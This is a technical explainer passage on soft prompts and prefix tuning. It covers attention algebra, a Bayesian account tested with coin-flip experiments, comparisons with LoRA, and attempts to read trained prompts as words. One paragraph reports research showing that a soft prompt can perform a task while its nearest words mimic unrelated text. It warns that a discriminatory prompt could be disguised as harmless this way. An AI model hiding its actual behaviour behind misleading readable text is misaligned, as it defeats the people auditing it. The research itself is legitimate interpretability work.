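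The formula is exact for any head as long as the real tokens enter the layer with the same vectors as they would without the prompt. This is true in the first layer, at least in models such as LLaMA, where attention scores depend on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. Inserting a prompt shifts the whole text but leaves those distances unchanged. Petrov and colleagues checked the formula on one head in LLaMA's first layer, using a one-vector prefix and a single test sequence. After they rescaled the weights on the real tokens to add up to 1, these matched the weights without the prefix, and the head's outputs matched the formula's predictions. One example is enough because the formula follows from algebra, and the check only had to show that the derivation had left nothing out.

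### How later layers turn a shift into new attention

A shift in the right direction can change a model's behaviour considerably even if the attention pattern stays the same. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with one attention layer on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do. Without a prefix, the attention outputs at the last input position were unrelated to the task the model went on to perform. With a one-vector prefix trained for each task, they formed four separate clusters. The attention layer probably works on all four tasks in parallel, and the shift causes the feedforward network to pick one of the results.

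In a model with more layers, the shifted outputs also feed into the next attention layer. The queries and keys there are different from what they would have been, so the scores can change too. Petrov and colleagues worked through two attention layers, leaving out the feedforward network and other components between them. If every position gives the prompt vector the same weight a in the first layer, their result for the second layer simplifies to

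`new score(i,j) = (1 − a)² × old score(i,j) + a(1 − a) × b(j) + c(i)`

Here b(j) is the score token j would get if the shift v(p) were the query. The last term, c(i), is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the weights. The first term shrinks the old differences between tokens, and the second gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the shift.

For example, two tokens might again have received weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the second layer without the prompt vector. The first token's score is then higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. With a = 0.2, the first term reduces this lead to 0.70. If b is 10 points higher for the second token, the second term adds 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 in that token's favour. The second token now leads by 0.90, and the attention the two tokens receive is split 0.29 to 0.71. The prompt vector has reversed their order in the second layer by changing the first layer's outputs,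 although it could not alter the 3-to-1 ratio in the first layer.

Some of the limit remains, because b(j) depends on the token that receives attention, not the one that gives it. In this simplified model, a prompt vector can make some tokens, such as numerals, more prominent for every position, but it can't add a new rule for which tokens attend to which, such as one that matches each closing bracket with its opening bracket. Fine-tuning can add such a rule by changing the matrices that compare queries with keys.

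Researchers don't yet know how much of this limit applies to a full-sized model. Feedforward networks respond nonlinearly, so a small shift can switch some of their units on or off, and dozens of layers compound the effect. In the October 2023 version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefix tuning "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning". In the version published in 2024, they changed this to "potentially less expressive" and left the extent of the limits in large pretrained models to future work. They have since shown that for some specially constructed weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from one sequence to another.

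In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-vector prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and plotted how the final layer distributed attention among the real tokens, leaving out the prefix. The pattern differed visibly from the original model's. The plots cover only a couple of inputs, so they show that attention can change in a deep model but not how much it usually does.

Wang and colleagues also compared the vectors inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a prefix, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for the unchanged model. At the 18th layer, similarity fell to 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. They treat similarity as an approximate measure of changed attention, though other internal changes would also lower it. A LoRA adapter left similarity at 0.998 but did better than the prefix on their classification tasks. A prompt can therefore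 change a model's internal vectors a lot without improving its answers.

### Competing with a long text

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of prefix tuning to a trade-off in the formula. When a(i) is large, the text has too little influence, and when it is small, the prompt has little effect. Longer texts make this worse. In the earlier example, the real tokens' exponentiated scores added up to 4 and the prompt vector's was 1, so the prompt got 20% of the attention. If a longer text raises the real tokens' total to 400, the prompt's share falls to 0.25%.

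Training can counteract this dilution with a small increase in the prompt vector's score, because attention grows exponentially with the score. Raising the score by 4.6 multiplies its exponential by 100 and restores the 20% share. But the same score would give the prompt 96% of the attention in the short text, unless the queries there match its key less well. The formula doesn't show how serious this trade-off is in practice. Zhang and colleagues' prompts work on answers thousands of tokens long, which suggests that dilution isn't the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues' prefixes may have failed simply because training could barely change them. In 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, each trained number could move by only about 0.08.

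### Why training only the input is more restrictive

Prefix tuning can set the prompt's vectors separately in every layer, which a soft prompt can't. In the 24-layer GPT-OSS model, a 256-vector prefix would have 17.7 million trained numbers, 24 times as many as a soft prompt of the same length. But a soft prompt is probably limited less by having fewer trained numbers than by being unable to adjust one layer at a time. A change that produces a more useful key in the fifth layer also alters the keys and values in the other 23, whether or not that helps.

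Once training is over, however, a soft prompt behaves much like a trained prefix. In a model where each position can attend only to earlier ones, the question can't affect the vectors at the prompt's positions, because it comes after them. The network therefore computes the same keys and values from the prompt for every question, so serving software can store and reuse them. The formula for one head still applies in every later layer, except that t(i) is now the output the head would produce from the real tokens as altered by earlier layers. A soft prompt placed after the question would work differently, because its vectors in later layers would depend on the question. Petrov and colleagues say their limits may not hold in that case.

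Adding more trained vectors at the input doesn't seem to make up for having none at the later layers. In Li and Liang's test on restaurant descriptions, increasing the number of input vectors from one to ten raised the BLEU score by 14 points, but twenty did no better than ten and scored well below a prefix trained at every layer.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a more general account of the restriction. Pretraining sets the rule by which a model updates its internal state as it processes each token, and further training of the weights can change that rule. A prompt can't change the rule, but it can put the model into a favourable state before the question arrives. Soft prompts loosen the restriction somewhat because they aren't limited to the states that real tokens produce. In the paper's experiments, they consistently improved predictions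 on the target task but couldn't make the model an optimal predictor for every target.

Soft prompts are also related to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the internal vectors of tokens already in the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) examines whether altering an existing token can reproduce the attention output that an added token would cause. Steering changes the token's key, which affects how much attention it receives, and its value, which affects what it contributes. The paper first matches the two methods at a single position, then identifies a family of internal vectors for which the match still holds. At positions whose vectors fall outside that family, the two methods could have different effects, because an added token's influence depends on the query at each position.

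### Masking the prompt from parts of the text

The algebra shows what effects a soft prompt can have, but not which of them matter in a trained prompt. The prompt could change how the model represents the question before it writes anything, or it could affect the answer directly as each new token attends to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects in their 256-vector mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS-Swallow by blocking some tokens from attending to the prompt.

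They used 60 written answers, 40 by the RL-trained teacher and 20 by the student with the prompt, and kept at most the first 4,096 tokens of each. On these texts, the average KL divergence from the teacher was 0.213 for the student alone and 0.032 with the prompt. The share of this improvement that remains under a mask is

`K = (0.213 − KL with the mask) / (0.213 − 0.032) × 100%`

| Which tokens may attend to the prompt | Improvement kept | Approximate KL from the teacher |
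|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.03 |
| Only the answer | 80% | 0.07 |
| Only the input | 33% | 0.15 |
| None | About 1% | 0.21 |

When only the answer's tokens can attend to the prompt, the model represents the question exactly as it would without a prompt, and 80% of the improvement remains. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require changing how the model represents the question. That change still contributes, since the prompt keeps a third of its effect when it can act only through the question. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly duplicate each other, and the question's contribution isn't just the remaining 20%. As a check, the last row shows that the prompt's presence in the input makes almost no difference when all attention to it is blocked.

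Li and Liang's experiments with a different model and task offer some support. They tried placing trained vectors between the restaurant data and the sentence to be written, where only the sentence's tokens could attend to them. With ten vectors, this scored only 2.5 BLEU points lower than a prefix that could affect both the data and the sentence. The comparison with a soft prompt is loose because these vectors were trained at every layer, but here too most of the benefit was available without changing how the model represented the input.

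The masks don't show whether the prompt affects every answer token in the same way. To find out, Zhang and colleagues let only the answer's tokens attend to the prompt, then replaced what each token received from it at layer 5 with the average over all of them. This reduced the share of the improvement that remained from 80% to 28%, either because some tokens no longer got the contribution they needed or because others got one they would normally lack. By contrast, the shifts in the first layer of GPT-2 were nearly constant, but there the prefix only had to help choose a single label.

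Together, the two tests suggest that the prompt acts more by influencing the model throughout the answer, with different effects at different steps, than by changing how the model reads the question. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the prompt mainly makes the student check its intermediate results. Encouraging the student to check helps after a doubtful step but interferes in the middle of a calculation. The answer's tokens draw on the prompt mainly in the early layers with full attention. GPT-OSS alternates full-attention layers with layers in which a token can attend only to recent text, so in those layers later parts of a long answer can't attend to the prompt.

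These results come from one soft prompt, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The difference between 80% and 33% is large, but they describe finer comparisons between the routes as tentative. They also measured only next-token probabilities on fixed text, so they don't show how many mathematics problems the student would solve under each mask. The balance could easily differ for a prompt trained on short answers. If the answer is a single word, there are no later steps for the prompt to influence, and its effect on the question may matter much more.

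## What does the training search for, and where does the search fail?

Each training step adjusts the soft prompt to make the target answers more probable. This doesn't explain what successful vectors have in common, or why training finds them for some tasks and not for others. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that pretraining produces a predictor that infers the task from the context, and that prompt training searches for the context that makes this predictor infer the target task. This explanation also predicts where the search will fail. Genewein and colleagues tested it on coin flips, for which the best possible predictions are easy to calculate.

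### Pretraining as learning to infer the task

The same text can have different continuations. Petrov and colleagues give the example of "I didn't enjoy the movie", which might be followed by more of the review, a label for its sentiment or a French translation. Genewein and colleagues treat each possibility as a task τ, a probability distribution over sequences. They describe pretraining as a loop that draws a task at random, draws a sequence from it, gives the network only the sequence, and adjusts the weights to predict that sequence better.

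Under these conditions, the best possible predictor is a weighted average of the predictors for the individual tasks:

`P(next token | context) = Σ over τ of P(next token | context, τ) × P(τ | context)`

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

`P(τ | context) ∝ P(context | τ) × P(τ)`

P(τ) is how often pretraining draws the task, and P(context | τ) is how probable the task makes the text so far. Tasks that make the context more probable therefore get more weight. No predictor has a lower average loss than this weighted average, because a network's average excess loss equals the KL divergence between the weighted average and the network, which is zero only when the two agree. A large enough network with enough training should approach the weighted average, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

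Small transformers trained on simple regression problems come close to the exact Bayesian answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) finds a gap below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. This is harder to check for large language models because nobody knows the distribution of tasks in their pretraining text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to models of practical size, but Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs could all make a real model depart from the Bayesian ideal.

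### The condition for success

A prompt comes at the start of the context, so it changes the weights P(τ | context) before the model reads the question. Training on target examples searches for the prompt that brings the weighted average of the task predictors closest in KL divergence to the distribution those examples come from. The individual predictors don't change after pretraining.

Genewein and colleagues show that this can succeed when the target is a single task τ* that had some probability in pretraining:

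`P_target(τ*) = 1 and P_pretraining(τ*) > 0`

Some sufficiently long sequence of ordinary tokens will then put nearly all the weight on τ*, and the frozen model will predict about as well as a model trained on that task alone. The condition doesn't specify how long the sequence must be, and a task that was rare in pretraining will generally need more evidence.

When the condition fails, a prompt may still improve the model but may not achieve the best possible performance. This can happen because the target is a mixture of several tasks, even if pretraining included them all, or because it requires behaviour substantially different from that of every predictor in the average.

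### A single coin

Genewein and colleagues pretrained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads (its bias) was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor for this data starts from a uniform distribution over biases, Beta(1,1), and adds one to the first number after each head and one to the second after each tail. From Beta(a,b), the predicted probability of heads is a/(a + b).

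The target task was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, which meets the condition for success because 0.2 lies within the range of pretraining biases. The best six-flip prompt for the ideal predictor has one head and five tails. After this prompt, the predictor's distribution over the coin's bias is Beta(2,6), so it predicts heads with probability 2/8 = 0.25. If the next flip is a head, the distribution becomes Beta(3,6) and the prediction rises to 0.33. The optimal predictor for this coin would stay at 0.2 after every flip.

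After six flips, the starting prediction is therefore still slightly too high, and new flips move it too easily. With no prompt, the ideal predictor's total loss over the next 50 flips is about 1.5 higher than that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias. With the six-flip prompt, it is about 0.6 higher. A longer prompt would reduce this gap further. For example, after 20 heads and 80 tails, the predicted probability of heads is 0.206, and another head raises it only to 0.214.

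One network was a transformer with one attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running internal state. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible hard prompts of six flips on each network and trained soft prompts of six vectors. The soft prompts reached optimal performance on both networks, while the best hard prompt did not. Training used sequences of 50 flips, but the predictions were nearly as good on sequences of 200.

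A soft prompt can do better than six real flips because it has more ways to affect the network. The ideal predictor responds only to the number of heads, so the 64 hard prompts can put it in only seven different states, each with six flips' worth of evidence. Training a soft prompt of six 128-number vectors adjusts 768 values, and the frozen network already has internal states for up to 100 flips. The later predictions are accurate, although plots of the transformer's activations suggest that the soft prompt produces states that real flips don't, rather than the state that follows a long run of them.

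The extra freedom depends on the dimension of the vectors. Genewein and colleagues also trained prompts in the two-number space that represents heads and tails before the embedding layer, but those prompts didn't reach the optimum. Large language models can also respond in more ways to a soft vector than to a token. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

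### The strongest evidence may not resemble the task

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* that the best prompt for a task doesn't always look like a typical example of it, even for ideal predictors and ordinary tokens. They pretrained predictors on two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and searched every short prompt for the one that best prepared the predictor for the 0.7 coin.

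The best prompt was all heads. Four heads and a tail would look more like flips of the target coin, but tails are more common with the 0.2 coin, so that prompt leaves 1.7% of the weight on the 0.2 coin, compared with only 0.2% for five heads. If the predictor had been pretrained on coins of every bias, five heads would raise its prediction well above 0.7. The best prompt therefore depends on the other coins used in pretraining as well as on the target.

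The same researchers found a similar effect in a gambling game with two slot machines of unknown payout. They trained predictors on the records of players of varying skill, then looked for eight-move prompts that would make the predictor play well. Moves by an expert player were a poor prompt. In the best prompts, the player explored little and kept going back to the better machine. These prompts matched the return from expert demonstrations four times as long. This may be because they distinguish a skilled player from an unskilled one more sharply than typical expert play, which includes some exploration.

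This helps explain how a trained prompt can outperform worked examples. Wenliang and colleagues caution that coin flips are far simpler than language and that their results don't predict how a particular large model will behave. But if perfect predictors respond best to unrepresentative prompts, better pretraining alone won't remove the effect.

### Why a mixture of two coins is harder

Genewein and colleagues then changed the target so that each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, chosen with equal probability. The predictor had to work out from the flips which coin had produced them. Pretraining had covered both coins, but the target was now a mixture of two tasks.

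The ideal predictor for this target starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that the coin has bias 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a few more heads, the prediction levels off at 0.8, because no available coin has a higher bias.

A prompt of three heads and three tails favours neither coin. It turns the pretrained predictor's distribution over coin biases into Beta(4,4), which also gives heads a probability of 0.5. But this distribution has a single peak at 0.5, so it favours fair coins, which the target never uses. After one head, the predicted probability of another is only 5/9, or about 0.56.

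| Flips seen after the prompt | Ideal for the two coins | Pretrained, no prompt | Pretrained, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The balanced prompt makes the predictions worse. With no prompt, the pretrained predictor nearly matches the ideal two-coin predictor for the first two flips. It does worse after the first tail because it still allows for coins with biases of 0.6 or 0.7. Over 50 flips, its total loss is about 1.5 higher than that of a predictor given the coin's bias, compared with 0.7 higher for the ideal predictor. The balanced prompt increases this excess to about 2.0. The other six-flip prompts increase it further because they shift the predictions towards one coin, which makes them poor for the other.

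To match the ideal, a prompt would have to leave the predictor's distribution over biases with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and little in between. No sequence of flips can do this if the predictor starts from a uniform distribution, because the result is always a Beta distribution with at most one peak. A longer prompt also makes the peak narrower, which concentrates the distribution around one bias instead of splitting it between two.

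Soft prompts aren't sequences of flips, so this proof doesn't cover them. In the experiment, six-vector soft prompts improved the pretrained networks, which no six-flip prompt could do for the ideal predictor. But they fell short of the optimum on both the transformer and the LSTM, and lengthening them to 25 vectors made little difference. Full weight tuning reached the optimum on both networks, as did LoRA on the transformer, the only network it was tested on.

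Prompt training followed the same procedure that had worked for the single coin, and each run used 256,000 sequences, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure. The result shows that a limit derived for ordinary tokens can be a good guide to what soft prompt training achieves in practice, though it doesn't prove that no suitable soft prompt exists.

### Mixtures in language models

The limit depends on the pretraining distribution as much as on prompting. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave them equally probable, so the distribution would keep both peaks. Genewein and colleagues also describe pretraining in which each sequence contains many separate runs of data from the same mixture. A long prompt made of such runs could then teach the predictor which mixture to expect. They consider such constructions somewhat artificial,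 but a web page with many similar records has a comparable structure.

Language models may be better than the coin networks at giving probability to several tasks at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave large models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks, such as adding two numbers and writing the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. The models often gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. But when a prompt contained equal numbers of examples for three tasks involving countries, GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to naming the capital than to the other two tasks.

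Xiong and colleagues then trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on tasks such as copying the second or the sixth character of a string. Each training sequence contained only one task, but when a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for two tasks, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about 0.5.

The two-coin target requires more than this, because a predictor must give weight to both coins at first and then shift towards one as evidence arrives. Xiong and colleagues measured the probabilities for the answer to a single query, so their results don't show whether a model would make that shift correctly. Many practical mixtures are also easier than the coin problem, because the question reveals the task. A prompt meant for both mathematics and programming doesn't need to keep both tasks likely once the user has asked for a Python function.

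If a single prompt fails on a mixture, several prompts can replace it. Wenliang and colleagues mention combining separately prompted copies of a predictor. For the two coins, one copy would be prompted for 0.2 and the other for 0.8. A short program could average their predictions, giving more weight to whichever copy had predicted the earlier flips better. This would reproduce the ideal predictor exactly if each copy predicted its own coin perfectly, but the program would be doing the inference that the frozen network couldn't do.

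### Tasks that pretraining did not cover

The account also predicts failure on tasks that are substantially new. Whether a task counts as new depends on the predictors that pretraining produced. Wenliang and colleagues' two-coin predictor, trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.7, can't settle on a bias of 0.6. A prompt can divide the weight between the two coins so that the first prediction is 0.6, but later flips move the weight towards the 0.7 coin, the closer match. From then on, the predictor's loss is about 0.02 higher per flip than that of a predictor that knows the coin's bias. A predictor pretrained on coins with biases across the whole range can settle on 0.6, even if no coin in its training data had exactly that bias.

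Petrov and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks that require some computation. They trained small transformers on lists of digits, then tried to make them perform a target task using prefix tuning. In most of the tests, they pretrained the models on the same four sorting and adding tasks as in their experiment on attention outputs.

| Pretraining | Target task | Before tuning | Prefix tuning | Weight tuning |
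|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort only | Descending sort | 0% | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| All four tasks | Ascending sort | 25% | 95% | Not listed |
| All four tasks | Descending sort | 25% | 90% | Not listed |
| All four tasks | Add one | 24% | 95% | Not listed |
| All four tasks | Add two | 22% | 98% | Not listed |
| All four tasks, deeper model | Ascending sort, then add one | 0% | 93% | Not listed |
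| All four tasks, deeper model | Count matching digits | 0% | 1% | Not listed |
| All four tasks, 4-layer model | Count matching digits | Not listed | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

Without a prefix, the model could only guess which of the four tasks to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. A single trained vector in the prefix was enough to select a task. This is the Bayesian account's simplest case, in which the model has already learned the tasks and the prefix only has to select one.

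Pretraining did not include the task in the sixth row, which is to sort a list and add one to each digit. But the model could already sort and add, and a prefix got it to do both. A soft prompt that succeeds on a new task may therefore have combined existing abilities rather than found a single ability that covers the whole task. The weighted average of four complete tasks doesn't contain this behaviour, so to explain this result the account has to divide tasks into smaller parts.

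Petrov and colleagues tested prefix tuning on the double histogram task, which replaces every digit with the number of times it appears, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer with two layers and two heads can be designed to do this, but prefix tuning failed even on a 40-layer model. On a 4-layer model, LoRA and a 12-vector prefix had the same number of trained values, but LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%, so the number of trained values can't explain the difference.

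Since a trained prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, these failures are evidence that soft prompts would fail here too. For the one-layer sorting model, the algebra of attention explains the failure, because a prefix can't reverse the model's preference for small digits within the same layer. For the deeper model there is no such proof, and training may have missed a prefix that works. The experiments also used tiny models that had learned four tasks, while a large language model has learned a far wider variety of operations to combine.

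*ReasonCACHE* (2026) argues that a prefix can also have the advantage over LoRA. The number of new output directions that a LoRA change to an attention layer's value matrix can add is limited to the adapter's rank or the number of independent input vectors, whichever is smaller. A prefix brings its own value vectors and can add one direction for each, so a long prefix can reach outputs that a low-rank adapter can't. This is consistent with the result from Petrov and colleagues, whose adapter changed the feedforward layers and whose task needed different computation. Together, the two results mean that neither method can do everything the other can. The argument applies less directly to soft prompts, which can't set the vectors in each layer separately.

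### How new is too new?

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) says informally that training succeeds when the new task is "not too different" from tasks in pretraining, so that the weights already contain the necessary circuits. This condition is reasonable but hard to apply, because the relevant similarity is between internal computations, which are difficult to inspect in a large model. It can differ from the similarity a person sees. Descending sort seems almost the same as ascending sort, yet Petrov and colleagues' one-layer model could not be prompted from one to the other. Adding one to a sorted list sounds like a new task, but a prefix could make the model do it. Without an independent measure of similarity, researchers may call a task new because the prompt failed. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that "substantially novel" is hard to define for the largest models.

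When a soft prompt fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model lacks the necessary knowledge or the training missed a prompt that would work. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests soft prompts on finding objects in 20 specialised image collections, with ten labelled images for each. Averaged over the collections, one to three trained vectors raised the frozen model's score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100, matching the best LoRA adapter. On the medical collections, the frozen model and the soft prompt both scored 0.0, while that adapter scored 0.7. The paper concludes that the model lacked the necessary knowledge and that no prompt could supply it.

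That may be right, but the adapter failed too, so the problem wasn't specific to prompts. A specialist detection model scored 0.4 on the medical images before training and 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same ten examples, so the examples contained enough information for a suitably designed model. The general model, which has to write each object's coordinates as text, may have lacked medical knowledge or been unable to locate such objects precisely.

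A prompt can simply contain a missing fact, unlike a missing operation. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the amount of new information any given transformer can learn through a prompt has an upper bound, however long the prompt. The number of separate items it can memorise also grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The theorem doesn't show that current soft prompts are near the upper bound, and a bound of this kind can be far above anything training achieves.

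The Bayesian account doesn't firmly limit soft prompts either, because it strictly covers only contexts made of real tokens. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that suitable soft prompts can make even an untrained attention network approximate a broad class of functions. The failures above are therefore best understood as limits on what training tends to find in a pretrained network.

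### When a prompt fits its examples but works badly

In the failures described so far, either no good prompt existed or training couldn't find one. Training can also find a prompt that satisfies the objective but makes the model worse. The 256,000 training sequences in the coin experiments represented the target almost perfectly, but with only ten examples, a low loss is much weaker evidence that the prompt is good.

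*Your Model Already Knows* compared several starting points for the trained vectors on nine image collections. Starting from the average of all word embeddings gave the lowest validation loss on every collection, but the best or joint-best detection score on only two. For a second model, Gemma-4-12B, the paper used a few held-out examples to choose settings for each collection. On eight collections, the chosen prompts beat the comparison by an average of 11.0 points on the held-out examples but by only 0.8 on the full test.

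The same paper applies soft prompts to robot control, where both the placement of the prompt and the small number of examples mattered. In the frozen model, π0.5, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate module called the action expert produces the robot's movements. The researchers used ten demonstrations for each of three simulated kitchen tasks and tested each version of the model in 60 attempts.

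| Method | Trained numbers | Move object to cabinet | Turn on tap | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Soft prompt, vision-language part only | 16,384 | 1.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Soft prompts in both parts | 49,152 | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 49,152 | Not tested | Not tested | 45.0% |
| LoRA, vision-language part only | 19.6 million | 23.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
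| LoRA, both parts | 26.5 million | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

With a soft prompt in the vision-language part alone, the model succeeded once in 60 attempts at moving an object, compared with three successes for the unmodified model. Changing the number of vectors, the learning rate or the length of training didn't reliably help. The researchers attribute the failure to the prompt's position. The action expert produces the movements and can attend to the vision-language part, so a prompt there affects the movements only indirectly. When the researchers also trained vectors for the action expert, the success rate rose to 23.3%.

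Position can't fully explain the result, because LoRA also reached 23.3% when it changed only the vision-language part. Useful changes could therefore pass from that part to the action expert, but the soft prompt didn't produce them. LoRA can adjust every layer that the action expert attends to, while a soft prompt changes only the input to frozen layers. The successful prompt avoided this problem because its vectors went directly into the action expert, so it is weaker evidence that the right images and instructions alone could have drawn out the same behaviour.

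On the drawer task, the frozen model already succeeded in 30.0% of attempts, and the fully trained prompt lowered this to 21.7%. Training had gone well, since the prompt fitted the ten demonstrations as closely as on the other tasks. The researchers attribute the drop to the prompt pushing the model towards the demonstrated movements in every situation. This does little harm where the model rarely succeeds, but here it overrode a method that often worked. LoRA, trained on the same demonstrations, improved the model substantially, perhaps because it can correct some of the computation and leave the rest unchanged.

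The drop from 30.0% to 21.7% is only five attempts out of 60, which could be chance. The comparison with early stopping is more convincing. The prompt succeeded in 27 attempts (45.0%) after 750 training steps and in 13 after the full 2,000. The researchers chose the stopping point partly using results from one of the three test runs, so 45.0% is probably a little too high. Even so, successes fell by more than half while training continued to improve the fit to the demonstrations.

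## Can a learned soft prompt be put into words?

A low training loss shows little about what a soft prompt has learned, so it would help to put the prompt into words. The text could describe what the vectors make the model do, or it could replace them, so that anyone could type it and get the same behaviour. Researchers have become fairly good at describing soft prompts, at least for simple tasks, but the texts they produce rarely work as replacements.

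### The nearest word

The obvious way to read a soft prompt, looking up the token whose embedding lies closest to each trained vector, usually produces gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) trained four vectors that make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer concisely. The closest words were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Their cosine similarity to the vectors was about 0.09, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

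Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, trained 100-vector prompts for a small T5 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The words nearest to the trained vectors were mostly unrelated Romanian ones, along with "Pokemon" and many repetitions of "yes". The repeated "yes" may be meaningful, because accuracy rose from 38% to 62%, as it would if the model had gone from always answering no to always answering yes (about 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes). It would be hard to infer such a change from the word list alone.

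A reader can at least see that gibberish is useless. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also be fluent and wrong. They took a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks and 62 texts that had nothing to do with those tasks. Of the texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. For each text and task, they trained a soft prompt to minimise

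`task loss + γ × (squared distance from P to the text's embeddings) / L`

The second term keeps each vector close to the corresponding word of the text. Training started from the text's embeddings, with γ = 0.01. For comparison, the researchers also trained prompts from the same starting points with γ = 0, which lets the vectors move anywhere.

| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near unrelated text | Overlap of nearest words with the text |
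|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as a free prompt, though its nearest words were a line of C++ code. Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts to stay close to accurate descriptions of the tasks. Relative to free prompts, these lost 1.6% in accuracy, about the same as the 1.5% lost by prompts kept close to unrelated texts, so being near an accurate description gave no advantage.

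The lookup fails because it assigns each token a whole region of the space, containing every point closer to that token than to any other. A vector can move within this region without changing its nearest word, and the frozen layers may respond very differently to different points. Larger models seem to allow more of this movement without losing accuracy. On two-label film reviews, keeping the prompt near unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to keep near unrelated text, and with four vectors the overlap with that text stayed below 60%.

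Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could present a harmful soft prompt as harmless by showing only its nearest words. For example, a soft prompt for ranking job applicants might discriminate against a minority group while its nearest words read like a fair description of the job.

These misleading prompts came from an objective designed to produce them, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that it does, in soft prompts trained for six models without any such penalty. For 84% to 100% of the vectors, the nearest word was still the starting token. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from it, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34.

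A trained vector can move far from its starting token and still be closer to it than to any other, because the space has so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size. A vector whose cosine with its starting token has dropped to 0.3 has only 9% of its squared length left in the original direction, but 0.3 is still much higher than its similarity to almost any other word. Looking up the nearest word therefore mainly recovers how the researchers initialised the prompt.

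The sixth model, GPT-OSS, is an even clearer case. Its prompt vectors turned by less than three degrees during training (a cosine of 0.999), though their lengths, which cosine doesn't measure, may have changed. The random starting tokens closed only 2% of the KL gap between student and teacher, while the trained prompt closed most of it. The same list of random words therefore describes both the starting prompt, which does almost nothing, and the trained prompt, which works.

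*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* found more informative matches by extending the lookup to images. Its vision-language model turns image patches into vectors in the same space as its word embeddings, so the trained vectors can be compared with both. When the query left out the object's name, the image patches closest to the trained vectors showed that object, while the nearest words stayed close to the blank space from which training had started. When the query included the name, the match with the object disappeared, presumably because the prompt no longer had to identify it.

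The same paper reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' finding that replacing vectors with their nearest words loses all of the improvement. The vision prompts had only one to three vectors, which may partly explain the difference.

### "Check your work" is a description, not a replacement

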